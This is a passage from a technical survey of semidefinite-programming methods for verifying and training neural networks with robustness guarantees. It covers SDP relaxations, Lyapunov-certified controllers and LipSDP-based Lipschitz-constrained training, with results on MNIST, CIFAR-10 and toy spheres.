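Dathathri and colleagues summarise the first two rows as improvements from 1% to 88% and from 6% to 40%. They capped the number of optimisation steps, so each convolutional instance took up to three hours on one GPU and each fully connected instance up to 15 minutes, though most finished sooner.

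The bound loosens as networks grow. On CIFAR-10, the gap between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy is 13 percentage points for the smaller network trained with mixed loss and 31 for the larger, adversarially trained network. Preliminary experiments with still larger networks showed wider gaps. The solver could run on them in principle, but Dathathri and colleagues expect useful guarantees to require a better relaxation or optimiser.

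All five networks are verification-agnostic because their training loss contained no bound, but their training still affected how easy they were to verify. Training with the "mixed loss", the average of the ordinary and adversarial losses, raised accuracy on clean images but made verification harder. With the "wider box", the attacks during training used $\epsilon = 4.4/255$ instead of $2.2/255$. For the larger network, this raised verified accuracy from 32.8% to 46.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 80.3% to 72.0%. Choosing the wider box to get a better certificate therefore trades clean accuracy for verifiability, much as certified training does.

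### How it compares with the alternatives

Results from Tjeng and colleagues allow a rough comparison with certified training. They verified a convolutional network that was trained on the linear bound and had nearly the same architecture as the smaller network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it classified at least 49.8% of test images correctly and robustly, and its clean accuracy was 60.9%. The mixed-loss network trained with the wider box comes close, with 47.8% verified and 67.8% clean. On MNIST, the network trained on the linear bound does clearly better, with an exact robust accuracy of 95.6% against a verified 87.8%. Training on the linear bound also made verification far faster, at 3.5 seconds per MNIST image and 22 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on ordinary CPUs.

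The SDP is also not always the best tool for an adversarially trained network. Tjeng and colleagues' solver verified 92.8% of MNIST images on an adversarially trained network with 4,804 ReLUs, about half as many as the smaller network above. But on a fully connected adversarially trained network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an earlier mixed-integer run verified only 34.4%, while the SDP verified 79.2%.

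Even if certified training does at least as well on these benchmarks, Dathathri and colleagues see two reasons to leave training alone. They argue that developers could then use whatever procedure makes a network most robust in practice, including one whose result is hard to verify, and that many training pipelines are hard to change, especially in large production systems. Both arguments depend on verifiers that can handle networks of the relevant size. The largest network Dathathri and colleagues tested had 20,000 activations.

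Their third argument applies even to developers who are willing to use certified training. Some changes to an image, such as different lighting or a different skin tone, have no simple formula, so researchers represent them with a generative network that turns a few numbers into an image. A proof about such changes has to cover both the classifier and the generative network, which was trained to produce realistic images rather than to be certifiable.

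Dathathri and colleagues verified the decoder of a variational autoencoder, a generative network trained to reconstruct MNIST digits from a short code. The decoder had about 10,000 activations. They checked whether the squared distance between the original digit and the output stays below a threshold when an attacker perturbs the code. The SDP can represent this distance directly because it is quadratic, whereas a linear program would need a further relaxation. The SDP could verify perturbations roughly 50 times as large as interval bounds could.

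### Later verifiers

More recently, researchers have tried to get the tightness of an SDP without the computation needed to solve one. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who may make any change to the pixels whose Euclidean length is at most $\rho$, so the allowed images form a ball instead of a box. Fast linear verifiers enclose this ball in a box. In $n$ dimensions, the box's corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, and the resulting bound can be loose by the same factor.

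These verifiers bound each layer from below by a linear function plus a constant. Chiu and colleagues keep the linear function and use an SDP to derive a better constant. For example, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is at least $-\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - 1$ on the box of half-width 1. On the ball of radius 1, the constant improves from $-1$ to $-1/\sqrt2$, and no larger constant is valid. Chiu and colleagues solved the dual by hand, so the verifier evaluates a formula with one extra parameter per layer instead of running an SDP solver.

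The largest network tested with SDP-CROWN has 2.47 million weights and about 65,000 neurons. On CIFAR-10 with $\rho = 8/255$, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 images, taking an average of 73 seconds per image, while PGD accuracy was 72.5%. The linear verifier it builds on verified only 2.5%. The attacker here is much weaker than the one in the previous table, where a corner of the box with $\epsilon = 2/255$ is about 14 times as far from the image as $\rho$ allows. On a small fully connected MNIST network, SDP-CROWN verified 32.5%, well short of the 53% verified by a full SDP.

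Chiu and colleagues retrained all of these networks to limit their Lipschitz constants, by adding the spectral norm to the loss, so the networks were not verification-agnostic. Their verifier uses the spectral norms of the layers to bound the hidden activations, so this training helps it directly. Multiplying the spectral norms was enough to verify 47.5% on the largest network in about a second. The retraining also seems to have reduced accuracy, since the MNIST networks classify only 79% to 89.5% of clean images correctly. The experiments show that the method scales, but not how well it would work on ordinary networks.

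Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) work on the relaxation itself in *(DNN)^2*. They write the input of each ReLU as a positive part minus a negative part, $\hat z = z - n$, where both parts are nonnegative and their product is zero. Products of nonnegative numbers are nonnegative, so the authors require the matrix of products to be *doubly non-negative*, meaning that it is positive semidefinite and all its entries are nonnegative. The activation SDP bound omits most of these nonnegativity conditions.

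In the two-unit example, only one choice of vectors, up to rotation, reaches the bound of $2.41\epsilon$ at the origin. For that choice, the product of the two negative parts is about $-0.21\epsilon^2$. The new condition excludes this choice, so the bound falls below $2.41\epsilon$.

For networks of practical size, the relaxation is too large for interior-point solvers, so Zhang and colleagues write the matrix as $YY^\top$, where $Y has only two columns, and search for the best $Y$. In a test on 100 ReLU networks, the result matched the exact answer in 95% of cases, and running time grew roughly linearly with network size. The 95% measures the tightness of the relaxation on networks for which an exact solver could also finish, so it is not comparable with the verified accuracies above.

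Unlike the dual methods, the search over $Y$ does not give a valid bound at every step. It can stop at a local optimum below the relaxation's true maximum, and that value cannot be used to certify the network. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second step, which looks for multipliers that prove the solution globally optimal. These multipliers are not unique, and those the solver returns may fail the test even when the solution is optimal, so the second step searches the valid ones by maximising an eigenvalue.

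## Training on the multi-layer semidefinite bound

The activation SDP bound handles several hidden layers and is fairly tight even on networks that weren't trained for it, so it is a natural candidate for a training loss. The obstacle is the number of SDPs to solve, because the bound depends on the input. An MNIST classifier would need nine SDPs for each of 60,000 training images, and these would have to be solved again whenever the weights changed. Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, avoided this problem by choosing a task with a single region to certify.

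### One large region

The motivation comes from control. To prove that a neural network steers a robot safely, engineers often look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that behaves like energy and falls at every step until the robot comes to rest. It has to fall at every state in the operating region, which is far larger than the box around a test image. Linear bounds are loose on such a large region. Verifiers can split the region into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces needed grows exponentially with its dimension.

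Soletskyi and Dalrymple reduced this problem to a classification task from Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which. A positive output $f(x)$ means the outer sphere. The safety requirement is

$$\max_{\|x\|_2 \le 1} f(x) \le 0,$$

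so the network must assign the whole inner ball, surface and interior, to the inner class.

A network that outputs $-1$ everywhere is safe but has an accuracy of only 50%. Lowering the output bias until the bound reaches zero makes any network provably safe, but the network then misclassifies more of the outer sphere. The accuracy of a certified network therefore depends on how tight the bound is relative to the difference in output between the two spheres.

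### The constrained problem

Write the SDP as the maximum of $\langle C, P \rangle + c$ over matrices $P \succeq 0$ with $\mathcal{A}(P) = a$. Here $P$ is the matrix of products from the previous section, with extra slack variables that turn the inequalities into equations, and $\mathcal{A}$ collects all the linear constraints. The network's weights $\theta$ enter through $\mathcal{A}$, $a$, $C$ and $c$. By weak duality, any vector $y$ for which $\mathcal{A}^\top(y) - C$ is positive semidefinite proves the bound $a^\top y + c$. Training becomes the problem

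$$\min_{\theta,\, y,\, S}\; \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^\top y + c \le 0, \qquad \mathcal{A}^\top(y) - C = S \succeq 0,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the classification loss. The problem isn't convex, because the constraints multiply the weights by $y$.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple solve it with the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), which improves one group of variables at a time. Let $r = a^\top y + c + s$, where the slack $s \ge 0$ takes up any room below zero, and let $R = \mathcal{A}^\top(y) - S - C$. Both should be zero. Each gets a multiplier and a quadratic penalty:

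$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \pi r - \langle X, R \rangle + \frac{r^2}{2\rho} + \frac{\|R\|_F^2}{2\mu}.$$

(The paper uses the opposite sign for the multiplier $\pi$.) One iteration runs as follows:

1. Minimise $\mathcal{L}$ over $y$, which means solving a linear system.
2. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $\mathcal{A}^\top(y) - C - \mu X$ and replace every negative eigenvalue with zero. The result is the new $S$, the nearest positive semidefinite matrix.
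3. Subtract $1.6 R/\mu$ from the multiplier $X$.
4. If $\|R\|_F$ is still above a tolerance $\delta$, go back to step 1 and leave the weights alone.
5. Otherwise, choose the best nonnegative $s$ and add $\alpha r/\rho$ to $\pi$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
6. Take one gradient step on the weights, recompute $\mathcal{A}$, $a$, $C$ and $c$, and return to step 1.

The first four steps form an SDP solver, and the last two train the network. Once the solver has converged, the weight update uses the gradient of the classification loss plus a nonnegative multiple of the gradient of the SDP bound. The multiplier $\pi$ raises that multiple while the bound is above zero and lowers it when the bound is below zero. Training on the gradient SDP bound instead required the developer to fix the penalty strength in advance.

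Steps 1 and 2 take time proportional to the cube of the number of rows in the matrix. Setting up the linear system is no slower, because the number of constraints grows linearly with the number of rows and each constraint matrix is the sum of a diagonal matrix and a low-rank matrix.

### Why a standard solver has the last word

In the gradient SDP method, an eigenvalue term made the bound valid for every choice of dual variables. ADMM has no such term, and it stops with a residual $R$ that is small but not zero. For any permitted $P$,

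$$\langle C, P \rangle + c \;=\; a^\top y + c - \langle S, P \rangle - \langle R, P \rangle \;\le\; a^\top y + c + \delta\, \mathrm{tr}(P).$$

The value $a^\top y + c$ can therefore be too low by up to $\delta$ times the trace of $P$. The setting listed for 40 dimensions is $\delta = 0.0033$, so with a trace of 50 the error could reach 0.17. For this reason, Soletskyi and Dalrymple always use CVXPY, a general convex optimisation package, to solve the SDP again for the finished network.

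Soletskyi and Dalrymple found $\delta$ to be the only critically important setting. If $\delta$ is above a certain threshold, the bound inside the training loop stops following the true SDP value and the resulting network is unsafe. If $\delta$ is too small, ADMM uses its iterations on the matrix variables and hardly updates the weights. The best runs used values between 0.0024 and 0.0081, which they found by an automated search over five settings for each network size.

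### Results on balls

All the networks had two hidden layers of width $h = 3d$. The largest had 40 inputs, 240 hidden units and about 20,000 weights. Every network in the table satisfies the safety requirement. The last column gives the time for $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting.

| $d$ | Accuracy | ADMM iterations | Training (s) | Verification, SDP (s) | Verification, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN (s) |
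|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.918 | 5,000 | 35 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.953 | 10,000 | 19 | 0.6 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 0.934 | 10,000 | 22 | 3 | 106 |
| 9 | 0.930 | 10,000 | 22 | 2.4 | 508 |
| 10 | 0.969 | 10,000 | 48 | 2.4 | 7,484 |
| 15 | 0.914 | 10,000 | 64 | 13 | timed out |
| 20 | 0.930 | 20,000 | 206 | 10.4 | timed out |
| 40 | 0.918 | 30,000 | 1,209 | 163 | timed out |

Accuracy shows no downward trend up to 40 dimensions. Each figure is the best safe network from a search, though, and the paper doesn't say how often runs failed. (The paper's list of best settings also gives a width of 60 for the 40-dimensional network, where the results give 120.)

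From 7 to 10 dimensions, the time for $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN grew about eightfold with each added dimension, while the SDP took a few seconds throughout. As on MNIST, though, the comparison favours the bound used to train the networks. Balls are also hard for linear verifiers. On the largest network that Chiu and colleagues tested, even the splitting verifier $\beta$-CROWN certified only 5% of images, far fewer than SDP-CROWN. The spheres experiments did not include SDP-CROWN because it came out later. Still, the steep growth in time for $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN would be expected from splitting.

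Obtaining the proof lowers the networks' accuracy to between 91% and 97%. The two classes are equally common and the networks make no errors on the inner sphere, so they misclassify between 6% and 17% of the outer sphere.

In up to 40 dimensions, a classifier may not need the safety constraint to be safe, and proving its safety may be the harder part. Soletskyi and Dalrymple cite Gilmer and colleagues for the claim that an ordinary classifier with a perfect score still has many adversarial examples, but Gilmer and colleagues found those examples in 500 dimensions. When they trained the same ReLU network, with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units, in 10 to 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors below 100. The attack could have missed errors, and their networks were much larger than the ones in the table. Soletskyi and Dalrymple report that when ordinary training produced a perfect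 and safe classifier, its weights were so large that neither the SDP nor linear bounds could verify it.

The task is also easy to solve without ReLUs. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer that squares its hidden units instead of using ReLUs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so a few formulas are enough to check whether it makes any errors on either sphere. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution in 500 dimensions. The spheres are therefore useful for testing the bound and the optimiser, but the certified classifier itself has no use.

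### How the bounds grow with dimension

Two theorems about random weights support the choice of bound. They assume that the width grows in proportion to $d$ and that each weight is drawn uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to its layer. Over the ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the SDP bound is $O(1 + \varepsilon)$, so it doesn't grow with dimension. Over the box $\|x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, it is $O(\varepsilon\sqrt d)$. The proof extends the argument of Raghunathan and colleagues to several hidden layers. Each layer can lengthen the relaxed vectors by at most the spectral norm of its weights, which approaches a constant as $d$ grows. The total squared length of the input vectors is at most $\varepsilon^2$ for the ball and $d\varepsilon^2$ for the box.

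The second theorem proves a lower limit of order $\varepsilon d$ for linear relaxations of networks with one hidden layer and no biases. This limit again comes from the excess that the triangles allow at $x = 0$, which here adds up to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{dh}/16$.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple state this result for both shapes, but their proof always takes the hidden units' limits from the box. On the ball, a unit's input cannot exceed $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of its weights, which is about $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$ in any dimension. With these exact limits, the same calculation gives about $\varepsilon\sqrt h/14$. A linear bound that uses them still becomes looser than the SDP bound as $d$ grows, but by a factor of order $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$.

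The theorems also provide little information at the sizes used in the experiments. For the box, with one hidden layer and $h = 3d$, the upper limit on the SDP bound is $0.91\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$ and the lower limit on the linear bound is $0.11\,\varepsilon d$. The limit on the linear bound exceeds the limit on the SDP bound only above about 70 dimensions.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple computed the linear and SDP bounds on ten networks for each setting and measured how far each bound exceeded the largest output that PGD could find. In almost all cases, this excess was about ten times larger for the linear bound than for the SDP bound. The SDP bound's excess hardly grew with the dimension $d$ on balls, and it grew more slowly than $d$ on boxes. For both methods, the excess was much larger on trained networks than on the random networks that the theorems cover.

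### Boxes

Training failed quickly on boxes. The data lay on the surfaces of two boxes, $|x_i| \le 1$ and $|x_i| \le 1.3$, and the network had to be safe on the whole inner box. All four runs took 20,000 iterations, more than the ball task needed at this size.

| $d$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.825 |
| 5 | 0.617 |

The last network recognised less than a quarter of the outer points, assuming that the classes were again equally common and that it made no errors on the inner one. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the SDP bound becomes too imprecise to guide training on boxes, because its excess grows with dimension on boxes but not on balls. They didn't test this explanation separately.

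A small example supports this. Each input $x_i$ feeds two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 1)$, and the network outputs the sum of all $2d$ units. The sum is zero inside the inner box and positive outside it, so the network solves the task perfectly. Interval arithmetic proves the network safe in any dimension because every hidden unit is zero inside the box.

The SDP bound is loose for this network. In the relaxed problem, $x_i$ can be a unit vector perpendicular to $e$, the vector that represents the constant 1. The vector $x_i - e$ then has length $\sqrt2$ and a component of $-1$ along $e$, which lets the first unit output $\tfrac12(\sqrt2 - 1) \approx 0.21$. The second unit can do the same, so the SDP bound is about $0.41d$, although the true maximum is zero. The network's output on the outer box never exceeds $0.3d$, so lowering the bias far enough to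 get a certificate would make the network assign every outer point to the inner class.

Interval limits on the hidden units would fix this example. Raghunathan and colleagues added such limits for deeper networks and found them essential, but the SDP that Soletskyi and Dalrymple write down has none. Some of the failure on boxes may come from this omission rather than from semidefinite relaxation in general.

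For future work, they suggest combining the SDP with splitting, or using tighter relaxations such as sum-of-squares relaxations. The doubly non-negative relaxation of Zhang and colleagues would at least exclude the vectors in this example, because it requires the product of the two units' outputs to be nonnegative, and here that product is about $-0.21$. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) gives conditions under which a related SDP is exact, for single neurons and for networks with one hidden layer. Both papers are about verification and do not train on their relaxations.

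### Why the outer sphere gets no guarantee

The method proves nothing about the outer class, even on balls. A convex relaxation that covers a region also covers its convex hull (the smallest convex set containing it), and the convex hull of the outer sphere includes the whole inner ball.

This happens because, in the relaxation, the condition $\|x\|_2 = 1.3$ fixes only the total length of the input vectors, including any parts perpendicular to $e$. A point inside the sphere can therefore meet the condition if perpendicular parts make up the missing length. If each hidden unit that is on at that point copies its input vector and the others output zero, all the constraints hold and the relaxed output equals the network's true output at that point.

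A proof that $f \ge 0$ on the outer sphere would therefore also prove that $f \ge 0$ on the inner ball. Together with the safety requirement, this would force $f$ to be zero throughout the inner ball, and requiring any positive margin for the outer class would make the problem impossible.

Cutting the outer sphere into pieces doesn't help in high dimensions. For the convex hull of a piece to miss the inner ball, the piece must lie beyond a hyperplane that does not cut into the ball. In 40 dimensions, the part of the outer sphere beyond such a hyperplane is less than a ten-millionth of the sphere's surface.

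### Splitting the region during training

Splitting can work for large regions in low dimensions. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a controller and its Lyapunov function together on linear bounds. They covered the operating region with boxes and computed an upper bound on how far the Lyapunov condition could fail in each one. The loss adds up the positive bounds and the violations that PGD finds. During training, they took each box whose bound was still above zero and split it in two along the dimension that lowered the loss most.

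The Lyapunov condition only has to hold on the *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the system provably settles. Here too, training could find a trivial solution by shrinking that set to almost nothing, so a further loss term keeps it large.

For a simulated drone with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million in 1.5 hours of training, and the final verification took 49 seconds. The best earlier method trained on individual counterexamples instead of bounds. Its controller took 1.1 hours to verify, and the region of attraction was one sixteenth the size. With eight state variables, training took two hours, and verifying 2.7 billion boxes took 0.8 hours. Shi and colleagues list low dimension as a limitation of their work.

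The difference between forty dimensions and eight doesn't show that the SDP is better, because the tasks are very different. The spheres are rotationally symmetric and involve no dynamics, while a controller's certificate has to account for a nonlinear step of the system's dynamics. Soletskyi and Dalrymple propose training policies together with Lyapunov functions on SDP bounds as future work, but their experiments include no control task.

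### Control policies under semidefinite conditions

Earlier work had used semidefinite conditions to train control policies, with a different relaxation. In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) trained networks to copy an expert controller while proving that the controlled system returns to rest. They describe each activation by a *sector*, a pair of lines through the origin that its graph must lie between. For a ReLU with input $\hat z$ and output $z$, the sector condition is $z(\hat z - z) \ge 0$. This is weaker than the equation $z(z - \hat z) = 0$ in the activation SDP bound, but it also holds for smooth activations such as tanh.

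For a linear system and a quadratic Lyapunov function, stability follows if a certain matrix has only negative eigenvalues. This condition is convex in the Lyapunov function when the weights are fixed, but it isn't convex in the Lyapunov function and the weights together. Yin and colleagues rescale the activations to obtain a convex condition, then use ADMM to lower the imitation error and enlarge the proved region of attraction at the same time. Their examples are a pendulum, an aircraft and a road vehicle. The guarantee requires a linear model of the system, and they set every bias to zero to keep the rest state in place, which they concede is "arguably an underuse" of neural networks.

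*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) still uses this approach. It trains a controller for small local power grids by alternately updating the network's weights and the matrices in the stability condition, with a penalty for disagreement between the two.

As of October 2026, training on the activation SDP bound itself seems to have been tried only on the spheres, and not on convolutional networks, image classifiers or control policies. Certified training still mostly uses interval bounds, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes as the method of choice despite their looseness. One likely reason is the time needed to compute the SDP bound. For the 40-dimensional network, which has 280 inputs and hidden units in total, each ADMM iteration took about 0.04 seconds.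 If the time grows with the cube of the size, a convolutional network with 10,000 activations would need about half an hour per iteration for a single region. The eigenvalue method of Dathathri and colleagues avoids the full decomposition, but they used it only on networks whose weights were already fixed.

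## Training under semidefinite limits on the Lipschitz constant

The activation SDP bound is hard to train on because it needs a new SDP for every region. The gradient SDP bound avoids this by using one slope limit for every input, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer. A separate line of work extends the single slope limit to networks of any depth, and measures the attacker's change by its Euclidean length instead of pixel by pixel.

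### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Let $f(x)$ now stand for the vector of all class scores. The network is *$L$-Lipschitz* if

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\, \|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } x',$$

and its *Lipschitz constant* is the smallest such $L$. Suppose the attacker may make any change of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$. The lead of the true class $y$ over a wrong class $i$ is the inner product of $f(x)$ with a vector that has $1$ in position $y$, $-1$ in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the attacker can reduce the lead by at most $\sqrt2 L\epsilon$. The network is therefore robust at $x$ if

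$$f_y(x) - f_i(x) > \sqrt2\, L\, \epsilon \quad \text{for every wrong class } i.$$

For a 1-Lipschitz network and $\epsilon = 36/255$, a common choice for CIFAR-10, a lead of 0.2 is enough. The same $L$ applies to every image, so checking an image takes one pass through the network.

A small $L$ proves nothing without large leads, because scaling down the last layer's weights shrinks both by the same factor.

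### The matrix inequality

The simplest upper bound on $L$ is the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices, as in the spectral bound for one hidden layer. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) derived a tighter bound, LipSDP, which uses the fact that the slope of a ReLU is never negative.

Take two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$, and let $\Delta v$ and $\Delta z$ be the resulting differences in the hidden units' inputs and outputs. For each unit $\Delta z_j = s_j \Delta v_j$ with $s_j$ between 0 and 1, so

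$$\Delta z_j (\Delta v_j - \Delta z_j) = s_j(1 - s_j)\,\Delta v_j^2 \ge 0.$$

The same holds for tanh and the sigmoid. Now consider one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_1 \sigma(W_0 x + b_0) + b_1$, and give each unit a nonnegative multiplier. Let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of these multipliers, and suppose that

$$L^2 \|\Delta x\|^2 - \|W_1 \Delta z\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\, \Delta z^\top \Lambda (W_0 \Delta x - \Delta z)$$

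for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. For differences that really occur, the right-hand side is at least zero, so the change in the scores is at most $L\|\Delta x\|$. The condition says that a quadratic form is never negative, which is a semidefinite constraint:

$$\begin{bmatrix} L^2 I & -W_0^\top \Lambda \\ -\Lambda W_0 & 2\Lambda - W_1^\top W_1 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

With two hidden layers, the constraint becomes

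$$\begin{bmatrix} L^2 I & -W_0^\top \Lambda_1 & 0 & 0 \\ -\Lambda_1 W_0 & 2\Lambda_1 & -W_1^\top \Lambda_2 & 0 \\ 0 & -\Lambda_2 W_1 & 2\Lambda_2 & -W_2^\top \\ 0 & 0 & -W_2 & I \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

and each further layer adds one row and one column of blocks. The differences in each hidden layer are variables of their own, so no term multiplies more than two of them. The gradient SDP bound has no such variables, which is why a second hidden layer gives it products of three. For fixed weights, the constraint is linear in $L^2$ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest $L$ is an SDP.

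A network with two hidden units shows how this improves on the product of norms. The function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is a ramp: it is flat up to $-1$, rises with slope 1 until 0, and is flat again after that. Both weight matrices have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. With $\Lambda = I$ and $L = 1$, the quadratic form in the constraint is

$$(\Delta x - \Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2)^2,$$

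which is never negative, so LipSDP proves the true constant of 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) traces the looseness of the product to the missing lower limit on the slope. In the example, the product bound would still hold if the second unit had slope $-1$, and then the two slopes really would add up to 2. With one hidden layer, LipSDP can never be worse than the product, because setting every multiplier to $\|W_1\|_2^2$ reproduces the product bound.

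The 2019 paper also allowed multipliers that couple pairs of units, which would have made the bound tighter. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved this version with a network of two tanh units that approximates a cosine. The network's slope reaches about 1, yet the coupled inequality holds for arbitrarily small $L$. Only diagonal multipliers give a valid certificate, because two units can start from different inputs, and the same change may then affect only one of them.

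### Alternating between the loss and an SDP

The constraint is no longer convex during training, because the weights are then variables too and are multiplied by $\Lambda$. Pauli, Koch and colleagues fix $\Lambda$, for example at the values LipSDP gives for an ordinary trained network. The constraint is then linear in $L^2$ and the weights.

One method uses ADMM with two copies of the weights. Gradient descent lowers the classification loss on the first copy, while a penalty pulls that copy towards the second. An SDP solver then chooses the second copy by minimizing a weighted sum of $L^2$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz bound, and a penalty for differing from the first copy. A multiplier update then pushes the two copies to agree. In a variant, the developer sets $L$ in advance, and the second copy satisfies that limit after every iteration, but the first copy may not.

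They tested the method on MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units:

| Training | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | Bound on $L$ | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 0.09 | 96.6 | 56 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 90.58% | 0.26 | 9.49 | 57 |
| ADMM with the Lipschitz constraint | 96.45% | 0.20 | 8.74 | 2,566 |

The semidefinite constraint gave a lower $L$ than penalising squared weights did, and reduced accuracy much less. Cross-entropy was also lower, which suggests larger leads relative to $L$. But Pauli and colleagues tested robustness only with random noise and didn't report how many images had a certificate. Training took about 45 times as long as usual, even on this tiny network.

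### A logarithmic barrier

Interior-point solvers keep a matrix positive definite by adding a barrier to the objective. In *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022) put such a barrier directly into the training loss:

$$\min_{\theta, \Lambda}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \rho \log\det M(\theta, \Lambda),$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights and biases, $M$ is the matrix in the Lipschitz constraint and $\rho$ sets the strength of the barrier. When the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ approaches zero, so does the determinant, and the barrier grows without limit. Training starts from weights small enough to satisfy the constraint and has to take steps small enough not to jump over the barrier.

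Each step needs the gradient of $\log\det M$, which comes from the inverse of $M$. Only neighbouring layers share blocks in $M$, so a Cholesky factorisation (which writes $M$ as a triangular matrix times its transpose) can proceed one layer at a time. The factorisation exists only if $M$ is positive definite, so attempting it also checks the constraint. Training doesn't require solving an SDP. The constraint also needn't be convex, so $\Lambda$ can be trained along with the weights.

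On a two-dimensional toy problem, the barrier method took 1.15 times as long as ordinary training, while ADMM took 79 times as long. On the reduced MNIST images, with hidden layers of 100 and 30 units, the barrier method took 1.74 times as long as ordinary training. It reached 98.2% accuracy with $L$ below 17, compared with 97.8% for ordinary training. ADMM reached 88.3%, but with $L$ below 8, so part of the difference may come from the stricter limit.

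The barrier method also worked on a network with convolutional layers, which was trained to tell real images from generated ones as part of an image generator. Training took 2.4 times as long as with weight clipping, the fastest alternative. The full SDP for this network was too large to solve after training. A cruder check gave an average bound of about 1.4 on the Lipschitz constant, although training had imposed a limit of 1.

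*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) reports that barriers and projections become a major bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. Even without training, LipSDP has "severe scalability issues" on deep and wide networks, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

### Lip-Loop

ADMM training on this constraint has continued. *Lip-Loop*, a method from ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, removes the need to fix $\Lambda$. It splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder, as in

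$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v) = \tfrac12 v + \tfrac12 |v|,$$

and absorbs the linear part into the weights. After a change of variables, the constraint is convex in $L^2$, the multipliers and the transformed weights together. The transformed weights depend on the original ones in a nonlinear way, though, so ADMM still has to tie the two sets together and the overall problem remains non-convex.

In their MNIST comparison, Lip-Loop reached 97.1% accuracy with $L = 9.8$. The 2020 ADMM method reached 96.3% with $L = 13.2$, and the barrier method 97.2% with $L = 16.9$. The SDP step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of hidden units, so Lip-Loop itself does not scale to large networks.

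For those, ul Abdeen and colleagues propose a variant that takes less computation and limits each layer separately. The best limit for a single layer is its spectral norm, so this variant again uses the product of the norms as its bound. They claim that LipSDP gives the same value as the product, but on the ramp LipSDP gives 1 and the product gives 2.

The variant also checks each layer within a random low-dimensional subspace, so its bound holds only with high probability. Even this weaker guarantee is doubtful after training, because the subspace stays fixed while the weights adapt to it, and the weights could grow in directions that the check misses.

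On ImageNet, the variant trained an 18-layer network in about 26 minutes, reaching 63% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of about 65,000. With this bound, the highest class score for an image would have to exceed the second highest by about 13,000 to certify the image at $\epsilon = 36/255$. The paper doesn't report certified accuracy for either method.

### Layers that satisfy the inequality by construction

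Instead of enforcing the constraint during training, developers can write the weights as a formula that satisfies it whatever numbers go in. Ordinary gradient descent then works on those numbers, with no solver and no barrier. Wang and Manchester's *sandwich layer* does this with

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2\, A^\top \Psi\, \sigma\big(\sqrt2\, \Psi^{-1} B\, h_{\text{in}} + b\big), \qquad A A^\top + B B^\top = I,$$

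where $\Psi$ is diagonal with positive entries.

To see that this layer is 1-Lipschitz, treat it as a network with one hidden layer. Its weights are $W_0 = \sqrt2\, \Psi^{-1} B$ and $W_1 = \sqrt2\, A^\top \Psi$. Choose the multipliers $\Lambda = \Psi^2$. The lower right block of the constraint is then

$$2\Lambda - W_1^\top W_1 = 2\Psi (I - A A^\top) \Psi = 2 \Psi B B^\top \Psi,$$

and with $L = 1$ the whole quadratic form becomes

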